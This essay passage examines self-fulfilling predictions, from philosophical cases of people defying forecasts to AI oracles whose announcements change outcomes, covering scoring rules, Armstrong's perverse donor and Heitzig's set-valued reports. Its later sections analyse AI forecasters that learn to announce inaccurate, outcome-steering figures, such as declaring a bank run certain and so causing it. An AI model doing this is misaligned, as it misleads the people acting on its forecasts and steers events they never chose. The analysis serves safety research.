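A person who tries to defy a prediction can still fail. Goldman gives an example in *Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life* (1968), reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012). He finds an old library book that describes his whole life and is right about everything he can check. At 3:03 he decides to refute it. He turns to the entry for 3:21 and reads, "He is reading this sentence." He shuts the book to avoid reading the sentence at that time, but then becomes absorbed in an earlier passage. When he remembers his plan, it is 3:21. He thinks the entry was for 3:19, so he believes he has already refuted it. He looks for the entry to make sure, reads the sentence again, and sees that it is for 3:21.

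Goldman used the story to argue that a determined world containing true predictions of people's acts could look much like ours. The book in it is a self-consistent prediction, since its entries stay true even though their subject reads them, in one case because he misremembers a time. Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a textbook chapter, describes a more competent rebel, Fred Schmidlap, who puts on green socks if the book about his life has him in pink ones, and switches again if its author tries to allow for that. No version of the book can be correct as long as Fred can read it first.

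The two stories are compatible because Goldman needs only one possible reader whose life agrees with the book, and Fred is a different reader. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist in some universe, but they regard it as a quirky exception, because every entry would have to stay true after the reader saw it.

### The silent observer

Rummens and Cuypers reduce the problem to a few equations. A voter will choose 0 or 1, and a machine must first print a prediction of that choice. The prediction is P, the choice is A, and the machine succeeds if P = A. The voter sees the prediction and always does the opposite, so A = not-P. The machine could therefore succeed only if P = not-P, which has no solution.

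The machine can't print a correct prediction even when it can compute what the voter will do. Suppose everyone knows that the machine prints 0 whenever it cannot find a solution. Everyone can then work out, and the machine can compute, that it will print 0 and the voter will choose 1. But if the machine printed 1 instead, the voter would choose 0.

An observer who stays silent has no such difficulty. She makes a separate prediction, P*, which has no effect on the voter, and sets it equal to his actual choice. The machine has no separate prediction to set, because the one it makes is among the causes of that choice. Rummens and Cuypers place their observer outside the universe, where she cannot affect anything in it. For Bob, the observer could simply be a researcher in the next room. If she knows his rule and sees the machine display 30 per cent, she can write "he will press the button" on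 a card, put the card in her pocket, and be right every time. MacKay had likewise allowed that if the brain is deterministic, an observer could in principle forecast a choice accurately as long as he kept the forecast to himself.

Bob could try to find out what is on her card and defy that as well. But Scriven noted that a person with n alternatives can falsify at most n − 1 predictors. Bob has only two options, so if the machine and the researcher disagree, he would have to choose which one to defy.

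Her task is harder if he has many options. She can infer his choice between two dishes from the rule "he does the opposite", but if the menu has twenty dishes, the rule excludes only the one the machine predicted. To predict his order, she must know more about how he chooses among the other nineteen.

### Whether Bob is evidence against determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. It can seem to imply that someone who knew enough could predict everything. Philosophers call the conflict between this implication and people like Bob the "paradox of predictability". According to Takacs, Karl Popper believed that limits on a physical system's ability to predict itself made even classical physics indeterministic in a sense, and that free will required this.

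A person's choices can be determined even if he always does the opposite of what is predicted. A simple computer program can print 1 when it reads 0, and 0 when it reads 1. Its input fully determines its output, yet no prediction typed into it will match what it prints. Scriven thought that his argument refuted only the idea that determinism implies predictability, not determinism itself. We could still explain afterwards exactly why the person chose as he did.

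Philosophers still disagree about what the paradox implies. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if the all-knowing intelligence imagined by the mathematician Laplace had to reveal its prediction to a device like this. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, finds the existing solutions inadequate and takes the paradox to favour the view, named after David Hume, that laws of nature summarise what happens rather than force it to happen. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any bearing on determinism. Dzhafarov disagrees in a published review, using the example of a demon who knows everything and tries to predict whether he himself will move in an hour. Whichever view is correct, the forecaster still cannot announce a figure to Bob that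 will be right, even if determinism is true.

### Whether randomising helps

Bob would be easier to forecast if he decided by tossing a fair coin, whatever prediction he heard, because an announced probability of 50 per cent would then be correct. Askell's argument therefore assumes that he does not decide at random. Scriven considered predictors who must name the option the subject will choose. Random choice makes their task harder, because they will be right only one time in n if there are n equally likely options.

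Scriven also claimed that a person can falsify predictions about how often he will do something. If the prediction is that he will do it r per cent of the time, he does it 100 − r per cent of the time. But this rule fails at r = 50, where it makes the prediction true. To falsify every such prediction, he needs a rule with a jump in it, like Bob's.

The forecaster could randomise instead. Statisticians have studied this for long series of forecasts, and they ask only for calibration over the whole series. In 1985 Philip Dawid and David Oakes showed that no deterministic method, meaning one in which the past record fixes the next forecast, can guarantee even this. An adversary who knows the method can compute each forecast in advance, as Scriven's avoider does. Dawid's adversary follows the same rule as Bob, so the event happens on every day with a forecast below 50 per cent and on no other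 day. Forecasts below 50 per cent are therefore much too low, and the rest are much too high.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated in the long run, even against an adversary who knows her method and the whole past record and chooses events however he likes. Her forecasts will be calibrated to within any margin she chooses, with a probability as close to certainty as she likes, as long as he chooses each day's event without seeing the forecast she draws for that day.

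A simplified version of a method that Foster published in 1999 shows how this works. Suppose that Bob decides every day whether to press the button, and that the forecaster uses only multiples of 10 per cent. She keeps a running error for each figure. So far, he has pressed the button three times more often than her forecasts of 40 per cent implied, and two times less often than her forecasts of 50 per cent implied. She now draws one of these two figures at random, giving 40 per cent a probability of two fifths and 50 per cent a probability of three fifths. (The figure with the larger error gets the smaller probability.)

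Her total error is the sum of the squares of the two running errors, 3² + 2² = 13. If she draws 40 per cent and he presses the button, the first error grows by 0.6 and the total becomes 3.6² + 2² = 16.96. The table shows the other cases.

| What Bob does | Total if she draws 40% | Total if she draws 50% | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses, without seeing the draw | 16.96 | 11.25 | 13.5 |
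| Refrains, without seeing the draw | 10.76 | 15.25 | 13.5 |
| Sees the draw and does the opposite | 16.96 | 15.25 | 15.9 |

If Bob has to decide before he sees the draw, his choice makes almost no difference to her error. Pressing the button makes the error at 40 per cent worse and the error at 50 per cent better, and she sets the probabilities of the draw so that the two effects nearly cancel. She can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring figures. A forecast of 0 per cent can't be too high and a forecast of 100 per cent can't be too low, so somewhere in between her record must change from too low to too high. Over many days, her average error shrinks to a small amount that depends on the spacing of the figures, and she can reduce it further by using figures that are closer together.

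In the last row, she announces the draw before Bob acts. He then picks the worse outcome for her each time, pressing the button after every forecast below 50 per cent and never after any other, as in Dawid's argument, so randomising gains her nothing. The total rises by about 2.9 instead of 0.5, and the gap widens as the errors build up. She can safely tell him that she will draw 40 per cent with a probability of two fifths, but she must not tell him which figure she drew until he has acted.

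She could still make her record look good by switching between 49.9 and 50 per cent, as in the example of the extra lane, but every forecast would again be wrong by about 50 points.

### What an AI could still tell Bob

An AI that must announce a probability to Bob is in the same position as Askell's machine. More data about him or more computing power would help it predict its error, but wouldn't give it a better probability to announce. It can be right about him if it keeps its prediction from him until he has acted. Otherwise, it has to answer a different question, such as what he would have done if he had heard no prediction.

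Making the answer vaguer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Bob is about to order from a menu of twenty dishes. The prediction "he will not order the soup" is probably true, but if he hears it and wants to prove it wrong, he will order the soup. "He will order something" is safe if he has to eat, but uninformative. The AI could also tell Bob that he will do whatever it announces is less likely. That is true and informative about his character, but it doesn't predict whether he will press the button.

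Few people are as consistent as Bob. If a person's defiance is less predictable and varies smoothly with the announced figure, the continuity condition holds and some announcement will come true. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people reject predictions under particular conditions, such as when they learn that the predictor wants to manipulate them or that the prediction rests on an urge they would rather not have. A man who hears that he will help his neighbour mend a shed tomorrow may see no reason not to, but he may refuse if he learns that the neighbour is using the prediction to manipulate him. An AI would therefore need to know how a person will react to a prediction before it could tell whether any announcement would come true.

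Silence also works only while Bob cannot learn the prediction another way. If he has a copy of the same AI and the same data, he can run it himself, read the prediction, and do the opposite.

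## Requiring a prediction to survive its announcement, and choosing among those that do

An AI that can estimate how people will react to each probability it might announce could restrict itself to those where g(p) = p, so that the probability is still right after people have acted on it. No probability meets this condition for a strict contrarian like Bob, but at least one does for most crowds, and for some crowds several do.

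### Why a reader needs such an answer

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher reads the AI's forecast for the bridge on the busy Friday. If the AI announces the baseline of 90 per cent, the announcement cuts the chance of a jam to 36 per cent, and she sends her ambulances on a long detour around a bridge that will probably be clear. A forecast of 56.25 per cent would match the chance she faces after the announcement, so she could weigh that chance against the length of the detour.

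For this reason, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use self-consistency as their standard of honesty. In their model, an expert's beliefs about an event depend on what she announces, and her report is honest if it matches what she believes after announcing it. A reader can base decisions on the report if the announced probability is equal or close to the resulting one. Without a limit on the gap between them, the true probability may be much higher or lower than the report, and the reader can conclude nothing useful from it.

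The dispatcher could correct the figure herself if she knew g. But Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows g and the people consulting the expert do not. This seems realistic, because someone who already knew how the city's drivers react to forecasts would have much less need of a forecaster.

They don't claim that self-consistency is enough. They write that a very capable oracle AI would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all. If it does, it should choose good self-consistent predictions over bad ones, if good ones exist.

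### Whether discarding false answers is a goal

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" that displays information and leaves people to act on it, as Google Maps displays a route. People on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, debated that year whether a system that only answers questions could be free of goals.

One commenter described an AI that revises its answers before printing them. It drops "X will happen" after working out that printing it would lead people to prevent X, and keeps "Y will happen" after working out that printing it would lead to Y. Nobody programmed the AI to care about X or Y, yet its revisions have led to Y. The commenter concluded that the AI now had a utility function, meaning a ranking of outcomes, with Y above X.

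A prediction that stays true once announced may also be terrible. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, repeats an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that he won't get rid of it and will soon die. He despairs and kills himself, so the prediction comes true and his treatment costs nothing. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a participant explained that the AI would count this as a success because the answer was technically correct and cheap, and the suicide played no part in the assessment.

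That explanation suggests a way to test the claim about goals, which is to change the circumstances. If reassuring the depositors stops working, an agent that wants a bank to survive will look for another way to save it. If the depositors change so that a forecast of failure would come true and a forecast of survival wouldn't, an AI that only discards false answers will announce failure as readily as it used to announce survival. Only the match between announcement and outcome stays constant. That match could be called the AI's goal, but only in the sense that giving correct sums is a pocket calculator's goal.

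The commenter was right about the effect, though. The requirement rules out some futures even if the AI isn't aiming at any.

If only one answer meets the requirement, as on the busy Friday, the AI has no choice to make, because its designers settled the answer when they imposed the requirement. If several answers meet it, choosing among them requires another criterion, which the person who asked the question hasn't given.

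### A bank with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with several answers. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces the probability p, the probability of a run becomes

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets is zero, so g(p) = p. The AI can therefore announce 10, 60 or 90 per cent and be exactly right.

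If the newspaper corrects its forecast each week by publishing the probability that resulted from the last one, forecasts near these three figures behave differently. At 0.1, the slope of g is 1 − 1.5(0.1 − 0.6)(0.1 − 0.9) = 0.4, so each correction reduces a small error to about 40 per cent of its size. The slopes at the other two figures can be calculated the same way.

| Self-consistent forecast | Slope of g | An error of one point becomes | Repeated correction leads |
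|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | about 0.4 points | back to 10% |
| 60% | 1.225 | about 1.2 points | away from 60% |
| 90% | 0.64 | about 0.6 points | back to 90% |

The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are therefore stable, and 60 per cent is the boundary between them. If the newspaper starts at 55 per cent, its fifteenth forecast is 11 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if it starts at 65. The instability of the 60 per cent forecast hardly matters for a single announcement, since announcing 61 per cent leads to a 61.2 per cent chance of a run.

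Designers might reasonably tell the AI to announce only stable figures, but that still leaves 10 and 90 per cent. Each is exactly right once announced, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, even though a run is nine times as likely if the AI announces 90 per cent.

An arbitrary procedure can then determine what happens to the bank. Suppose the AI announces the lowest figure that passes. If someone asks for the probability of a run, it announces 10 per cent. If someone asks for the probability that there is *no* run, the figures that pass are 10, 40 and 90 per cent, so the AI again announces 10 per cent, which now means a 90 per cent chance of a run. The wording of the question determines whether the bank will probably fail, although the AI is neither for nor against banks. Choosing at random among the figures that pass would remove the effect of the wording but leave the depositors'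 savings to chance, and an AI trained to maximise a score will favour whichever figure scores highest.

Some reaction functions rule out this problem. If each extra point in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than some fixed fraction of a point, g has exactly one fixed point. The bank's reaction function fails this test around 60 per cent, where the slope is above 1. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a model reports fixed points, people could try to use it only where there is a single desirable one. That is sensible but hard to do, because in their set-up the people asking questions don't know g, so they would have to rely on the AI to tell them which questions are safe to ask.

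A looser accuracy requirement gives the AI more predictions to choose from. With the bank's reaction function, every announcement from 10 to 90 per cent is right to within 5.4 points, so if the designers accept errors of up to six points, the AI can announce any figure in that range.

### How far a true answer can be from the baseline

Armstrong (2019), in *Predicting perverse donors*, argues that the only accurate prediction may be arbitrarily bad for the person who asks for it. A rich donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give anything up to £2,000,000. Before handing over the cheque, he has the charity predict his gift. Whatever it predicts, he will tear up the cheque and write a new one for £1 less than the prediction, but never for less than £0. If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it gets £999,999, so the prediction is wrong. The only accurate prediction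 is £0, and the charity then gets nothing.

If the donor adds a pound instead, up to his limit, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The size of the original cheque makes no difference in either case. Armstrong calls self-consistent predictions "self-confirming" and concludes that they have no general link to what would have happened without a prediction. Accepting predictions that are right to within a pound does not create such a link, because every amount from nothing to £2,000,000 then counts as accurate.

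A commenter objected that the charity should name the highest figure it can. Armstrong agreed that this is obvious for somebody who wants money. The charity would predict £2,000,000, receive £1,999,999 and be wrong by a pound. But a forecaster who insists on exact accuracy gives up the whole donation to avoid that one-pound error.

The word "arbitrarily" needs a qualification, because a self-consistent prediction can be very bad only if an announcement can move people a long way. A self-consistent prediction equals the outcome that follows it, so its distance from the baseline is exactly how far the announcement moved the outcome. If no forecast can change the chance of a jam by more than three points, every self-consistent forecast lies within three points of the baseline. The donor's quirk can move his gift a million pounds from the original cheque, even though it moves it only a pound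 from the prediction.

Armstrong accepts that few donors are like this. Gifts usually come from deliberate decisions, often by several people, and real self-fulfilling predictions tend to occur where events could easily have gone either way. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. He imagines owning a company worth $1 million, with a yearly profit of $100,000, and asking an AI to predict next year's profit. If it answers zero, he may assume a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the answer true. If it answers $10 million, he may look for the one risky project that could earn that much, cancel the others and put all the money into it.

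Armstrong's most exotic case is a forecast profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into two-digit and one-digit numbers, with each replaced by the corresponding letter of the alphabet, the digits spell "SUPERINT". The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns him exactly that sum. This requires an AI that can find such a number and an owner who thinks of decoding it, and Armstrong says that a simple predictor without a good model of the world might never find one. One commenter argued that past data couldn't teach a predictor such tricks at all. Armstrong replied that it might learn them gradually, since even ordinary forecasts change behaviour a little and give it practice. The example of the company that closes after a forecast of zero profit is more troubling, because the forecast looks ordinary and nobody has to decode it.

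### When nobody programs the search

In the cases so far, the AI has searched for self-consistent answers because its designers told it to. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published on LessWrong in October 2019, is about a prediction machine trained on data by a method like the one used for today's neural networks. An engineer in the story argues that once the machine takes its own prediction into account, it is calculating the probability of an event given that same event, which has to be one.

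John Maxwell replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling predictions by default. While it is computing a prediction, it has no access to the result. Its model of the world may contain an object called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but nothing leads it to identify that object as itself, just as a student of neuroscience does not know by introspection how her own brain works. A commenter, evhub, disagreed, arguing that training favours simple models, and that a model that uses the same machinery for predicting and for representing itself is simpler than one that stores the information twice.

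Demski responded that a system that explicitly turns its predictions into fixed points has "handles" on the world, because choosing among self-fulfilling predictions means choosing what happens. Its designers must then decide how it chooses, even if they only make the choice random. A system that doesn't explicitly search for fixed points lacks these handles, but it may still drift towards self-fulfilling predictions, or it may keep giving answers that become false once announced.

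Demski illustrates the drift with a person who often asks the machine what he will do, and who tends to do what it predicts if he can see how. Suppose he walks in the park slightly more often than by the river. The machine predicts the park, he takes the suggestion, and the park's share of his recorded walks grows. After some months, he walks almost nowhere else. He and the machine have arrived at a self-consistent prediction without either of them searching for one.

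Leaving the requirement out of the design therefore doesn't prevent the selection. With an explicit search, designers can at least see where the selection happens and write a rule for it.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes such a rule. It is fixed in advance and determines a set of probabilities, which the AI announces instead of a single one. Heitzig accepts answers that influence people, since people ask questions in order to be influenced by the answers. But he objects to letting the AI choose among several self-consistent answers, because a capable system could use that choice to bring about outcomes it favours.

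His example is a founder who asks an AI how likely her new company is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. The self-consistent answers are 10, 80 and 90 per cent. As with the bank's forecasts, 10 and 90 are stable but 80 is not.

To define the rule, Heitzig extends the reaction function g from single numbers to sets. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the AI announces the set C. If C contains only the number p, f(C) equals g(p). If C is empty, the AI has in effect declined to answer, so f(C) is the baseline.

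The simplest requirement would be that f(C) lies somewhere in C. This doesn't single out an answer, because the set containing only 10 per cent and the set containing only 90 per cent both satisfy it, even though they don't overlap. It also allows the AI to announce "between 0 and 100 per cent" every time. And it doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. If the AI says "10 or 90 per cent" and the founder decides to believe the 90, her belief is still consistent with the answer.

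Heitzig therefore asks for more. He calls a set C *strongly self-consistent* if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The right-hand side is the set of outcomes that result if readers narrow the answer to any part C′ and act as if the AI had announced only that part. The equation requires every such outcome to be in C, so the answer stays true however readers narrow it. It also excludes from C any number that isn't one of these outcomes.

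Let F(C) stand for the right-hand side. The operator F turns one set into another, and its fixed points are the strongly self-consistent sets. F is monotone, meaning that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because the enlarged set keeps all the parts of C. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a monotone operator on sets like these has a smallest fixed point, contained in all the others.

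The proof uses sets that are *closed under F*, meaning sets C with F(C) ⊆ C. Let L be the set of numbers that belong to every such C. (At least one such C exists, because the set of all probabilities is closed under F.) If C is closed under F, then L ⊆ C, and since F is monotone, F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. This holds for every such C, so F(L) ⊆ L. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is also closed under F and therefore contains L. Hence F(L) = L. Any other fixed point is also closed under F, so it contains L.

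Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this argument does not require continuity. It also identifies one particular fixed point, which Heitzig proposes the AI should report. If announcements do not affect the outcome, as with Halley's comet, the smallest set contains only the ordinary probability.

The AI can build the set up from the empty set. The empty set's only subset is itself, so the first step gives the baseline. The AI then works out what would happen if it announced the baseline, adds that figure to the set, works out the reactions to every subset of the new set, and continues. The set may approach a limit without reaching it, so Heitzig includes such limits in the answer.

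These sets can be awkward to report, and he also considers a version in which the answer must be an interval. He proves that the interval takes a simple form if the function g is continuous and never falls as p rises, and if an announced range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual values. The interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent figure that a forecaster would reach by starting at the baseline and correcting repeatedly. If the chance of a run on the bank is 50 per cent without a forecast, and repeated correction leads to 10 per cent, the AI reports "10 to 50 per cent".

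### Two rules for the founder

Heitzig works through the founder's case with a baseline of 40 per cent. He assumes that she reacts to the midpoint of the announced range, and that a wide range unsettles her and pulls the outcome back towards the baseline.

The smallest strongly self-consistent set then contains every probability from 10 to about 26 per cent, along with scattered values up to 40. It does not contain 80 or 90 per cent. Corrections that start at 40 per cent lead down to 10, because 40 is below the unstable figure of 80, so the more hopeful forecasts never come up. (Her reaction to ambiguity breaks the condition on ranges, which is why the set has gaps. If the answer must be an interval, it is still 10 to 40 per cent.)

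Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule, which is to report the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains both the baseline and every self-consistent single figure. For the founder, that set is the whole interval from 10 to 90 per cent.

| What the AI announces | The founder's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| The smallest set (10% to about 26%, with scattered values up to 40%) | about 22% |
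| The even-handed set (10% to 90%) | about 41% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |

Both sets contain the outcome that follows their announcement, so both are correct. The smallest set is more informative, but announcing it discourages the founder so much that her chance of success falls by almost half. The even-handed set tells her very little, but it leaves her chance of success roughly what it would have been if she hadn't asked.

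Heitzig thinks it is right that the smallest set excludes the higher figures, because someone who starts honestly from the baseline would not reach them. That fairly describes repeated correction. But the founder asked only once, and an announcement of 90 per cent would have been just as true as one of 10.

### The same rules applied to elephants and traffic

For the woman with the newspaper, building the set from below starts with the baseline of 2 per cent. The second step adds 98 per cent, the result of any announcement, and later steps change nothing. The answer is therefore "2 or 98 per cent", or "between 2 and 98 per cent" if it must be an interval. The even-handed rule gives the same result. This answer is true but gives her almost no information, whereas 98 per cent alone would have been exactly right.

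The busy Friday example has the same defect. Although a prediction of 56.25 per cent would be right on its own, Heitzig's set must contain the baseline of 90 per cent and the 36 per cent that would follow if drivers heard the baseline. If drivers react to a range as they would to some figure within it, the interval is 36 to 90 per cent. For the contrarian by the lift, whose baseline is also 90 per cent, the interval is 0 to 100 per cent. An answer always exists, even for him, only because the method allows intervals that give no information.

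The sets are wide in these cases because they must contain the baseline. Heitzig counts the empty set as a part of every answer, so the report has to allow for a reader who acts as if the AI had said nothing. The founder could perhaps do that by ignoring the report, but the woman with the newspaper can't act as if she had never heard the word "elephants".

Leaving out the empty part would not work, because the empty set would then be the smallest solution to the equation and the AI would give no answer. The designers could ask for the smallest non-empty set, but in the founder's case the set containing only 10 per cent and the set containing only 90 per cent would both qualify, and the AI would again have to choose. It might be better to report a single figure when exactly one is self-consistent, and a set only when several are. That rule is also fixed in advance, and it would give 98 per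 cent for the elephants and 56.25 per cent for the bridge.

The result also depends on who raises the subject. If the woman asks an AI whether she will think about elephants, she is already thinking about them, so the probability is 98 per cent even if the AI refuses to answer. The baseline is therefore also 98 per cent, and Heitzig's set shrinks to that one figure.

### Whether choosing the rule is choosing the outcome

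Heitzig distinguishes several meanings of "unbiased". His rule leaves the AI nothing to select. Unlike the search from zero upwards, it also treats high and low probabilities alike, so asking whether the bank will survive gives an answer equivalent to asking whether it will fail. But the smallest set may not contain every self-consistent figure, and Heitzig calls the choice between his two rules a real modelling decision.

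That decision makes a difference of about 19 percentage points for the founder. The people who design the AI therefore choose among outcomes when they choose the rule. But they choose once, before anyone has asked about a particular company, so they can't easily use the rule to help one founder and harm another. An AI that chooses its answer separately for each question could do that. Moving the choice to the designers is safer, but it doesn't make the choice neutral.

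The rule also depends on estimates, and small errors in them can matter a great deal near an unstable figure. If the baseline for the bank is 59 per cent, the interval rule gives "10 to 59 per cent", and if it is 61 per cent, "61 to 90 per cent". Heitzig would say that the jump belongs there, because repeated corrections change direction at 60 per cent. But an AI that misjudges the baseline by two points could tell depositors to expect the opposite of what it should have told them.

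Such an error would be hard to detect. If the AI always answers, nobody sees what happens when it doesn't, and Heitzig lists estimating reactions to reports the AI never makes as an open question. He would separate the network that estimates reactions from the search that selects the report, and would grade the network only on accuracy. As long as training gives the network no feedback about which report the search selected, the network has no incentive to bias its estimates, though they can still be wrong.

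Designers could also choose among outcomes openly. The Scientist AI programme, a plan for AI that predicts without pursuing goals, would allow rules that favour whichever consistent answer has the lower predicted probability of harm, as long as people write the rules down in advance and others can audit them. In the bank example, an AI following such a rule would announce 10 per cent, which is accurate and probably avoids a run. In an election where forecasting a win for either candidate would make that candidate win, somebody would first have to decide which candidate's victory counts as the harm.

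## What an AI rewarded for accuracy learns to announce

Designers can write down a rule for choosing among self-consistent answers, but most forecasting AIs learn their habits in training. A training program scores the AI's forecasts against what happened and adjusts the AI to score better, so what it learns to announce depends on which announcements score well. Since the 1950s, statisticians have had scores that favour an honest forecast of an event if the forecast can't affect that event. When the forecast can affect the event, the same scores may favour a false one.

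### Why honesty pays when nobody reacts

A forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent. Suppose her employer pays her the probability she announced for the outcome that occurs, so that announcing an 80 per cent chance of rain earns her 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. If she announces p, her expected pay is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This increases with p, so she does best by claiming that rain is certain.

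A *proper scoring rule* removes the temptation. One such rule is the quadratic score, which doubles the probability she gave to what happened and then subtracts p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability she announced for rain. Announcing 70 per cent now scores 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry, which averages 0.58 given her belief that rain is 70 per cent likely. Announcing 100 per cent scores 1 or −1, which averages only 0.40.

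The same holds for any event. If its true probability is f, the expected score for announcing p is

2(pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)) − p² − (1 − p)²,

which can be rearranged as

f² + (1 − f)² − 2(p − f)².

She can't change the weather, so the first two terms are fixed, and she loses points whenever p differs from f. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The Brier score, which is the squared error, is a rescaled version of the quadratic score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. Language models learn to predict text by maximising this score.

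Even an honest forecaster scores higher on average for some events than for others. Her expected score is f² + (1 − f)², where f is the probability of the event, so it is 1 for a certainty and 0.5 for a coin toss. This does no harm in weather forecasting, because she can't make the weather more predictable.

### What scores best when depositors react

An AI that forecasts a bank run may be able to make the outcome more predictable. In the example from Oesterheld and colleagues, depositors react in such a way that announcements of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are each exactly right. To score any announcement, one replaces f in the formula with g(p). (The scores in the table are an original calculation from their reaction function, not figures from their paper.)

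| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI scores highest by announcing that a run is certain, although the true probability is then 94.6 per cent. The exaggeration lowers its score by only 2(1 − 0.946)², or about 0.006. Raising the probability from 90 to 94.6 per cent adds far more, because it makes the outcome easier to predict and increases the first two terms of the formula from 0.820 to 0.898.

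An AI that maximises this score would therefore cause a run about 19 times in 20, even though it could have accurately announced 10 per cent. The highest-scoring announcement that keeps the bank open is about 3 per cent, which is also inaccurate and scores lower. The logarithmic score gives a similar result. It penalises false certainty without limit, so the AI would announce about 97 per cent rather than 100, which leads to a run about 94 per cent of the time.

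Restricting the AI to self-consistent answers would remove the exaggeration but not the preference for predictable outcomes. Under every strictly proper rule, the expected score for an accurate answer follows a curve that bends upwards, like f² + (1 − f)². Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the best-scoring self-consistent answer to a yes-or-no question is therefore always the highest or the lowest available. The quadratic score treats the two outcomes alike, so answers of 10 and 90 per cent get the same expected score. An asymmetric rule would favour one of them, and its designer might not notice that her choice of rule had decided whether the bank survived.

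The problem can arise even when only one prediction would stay true once announced. On the busy Friday, where g(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, that prediction is 56.25 per cent, and it scores 0.508. Announcing 54.5 per cent scores 0.509, because slightly more drivers then come to the bridge and the chance of a jam rises to 57.3 per cent, a little further from 50 per cent. The best-scoring prediction is therefore almost three percentage points too low, and announcing it makes the traffic slightly worse.

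### Whether a better score would solve it

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a reaction function with only one self-consistent forecast under which some other forecast scores higher. Their proof begins with a crowd that makes any forecast come true exactly. Because the curve of scores bends upwards, some other figure scores more than, say, 60 per cent. If the crowd's reaction is then weakened very slightly, so that only a forecast of 60 per cent comes exactly true, the scores also change very slightly, and the other figure still scores higher.

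For instance, let g(p) = 0.9p + 0.06. The only self-consistent forecast is 60 per cent, with a quadratic score of 0.52. Announcing 100 per cent makes the event 96 per cent likely and scores 0.92.

One might hope that such cases are rare, but a little calculus suggests otherwise. If s is the slope of g at p, then raising p slightly changes the quadratic score at the rate

4(g(p) − p) + (4p − 2)s.

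The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards moving the outcome away from 50 per cent. At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero, so unless the forecast is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, it can be the best one only if the second term is also zero. That requires p to be 50 per cent or the slope to be zero, and either would usually be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the general version, in which a smooth reaction function is picked at random from a suitably varied collection. The best-scoring forecast is then "almost surely" (with probability 1) not self-consistent.

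The theorem leaves out some important cases, because a flat reaction function is not always a coincidence. The reaction functions for Halley's comet and the woman with the newspaper are both flat, and an AI that maximises the quadratic score would correctly announce 98 per cent to her. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the error is, and an error of a tenth of a point would hardly matter.

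For the quadratic score, the same expression gives the size of the error. If the best-scoring forecast lies between 0 and 100 per cent, the two terms cancel there, so the error equals the slope times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. The error can never exceed half the steepest slope. Suppose that raising the forecast by ten points raises the event's probability by only two, with g(p) = 0.7 + 0.2p. The self-consistent forecast is 87.5 per cent, but the best-scoring one is 100 per cent, which makes the event's actual probability 90 per cent. So even a fairly weak reaction can produce an error of ten points. For the logarithmic score, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive is about 4.5 points at the same slope.

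If designers know a limit on how steep g can be, they can in principle make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as they like. They need a rule whose penalty for a given misreport grows exponentially from one end of the scale to the other, so that it always exceeds what the AI would gain by moving the outcome. On the busy Friday, guaranteeing an error of at most one point this way would mean penalising a small misreport near two thirds about 22,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. An AI trained with such a rule might forecast very badly near one half, where mistakes would carry almost no penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect.

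With three or more outcomes, no rule gives such a guarantee. A designer can arrange the stakes along the line from 0 to 1 when there are two outcomes, but a forecast over three outcomes can move in any direction across a triangle, and no arrangement protects against every direction. For weak reactions, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the strength of the reaction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reaches a similar impossibility result for forecasts that may affect outcomes in any way, and explores forecasts conditional on people's responses as a possible solution.

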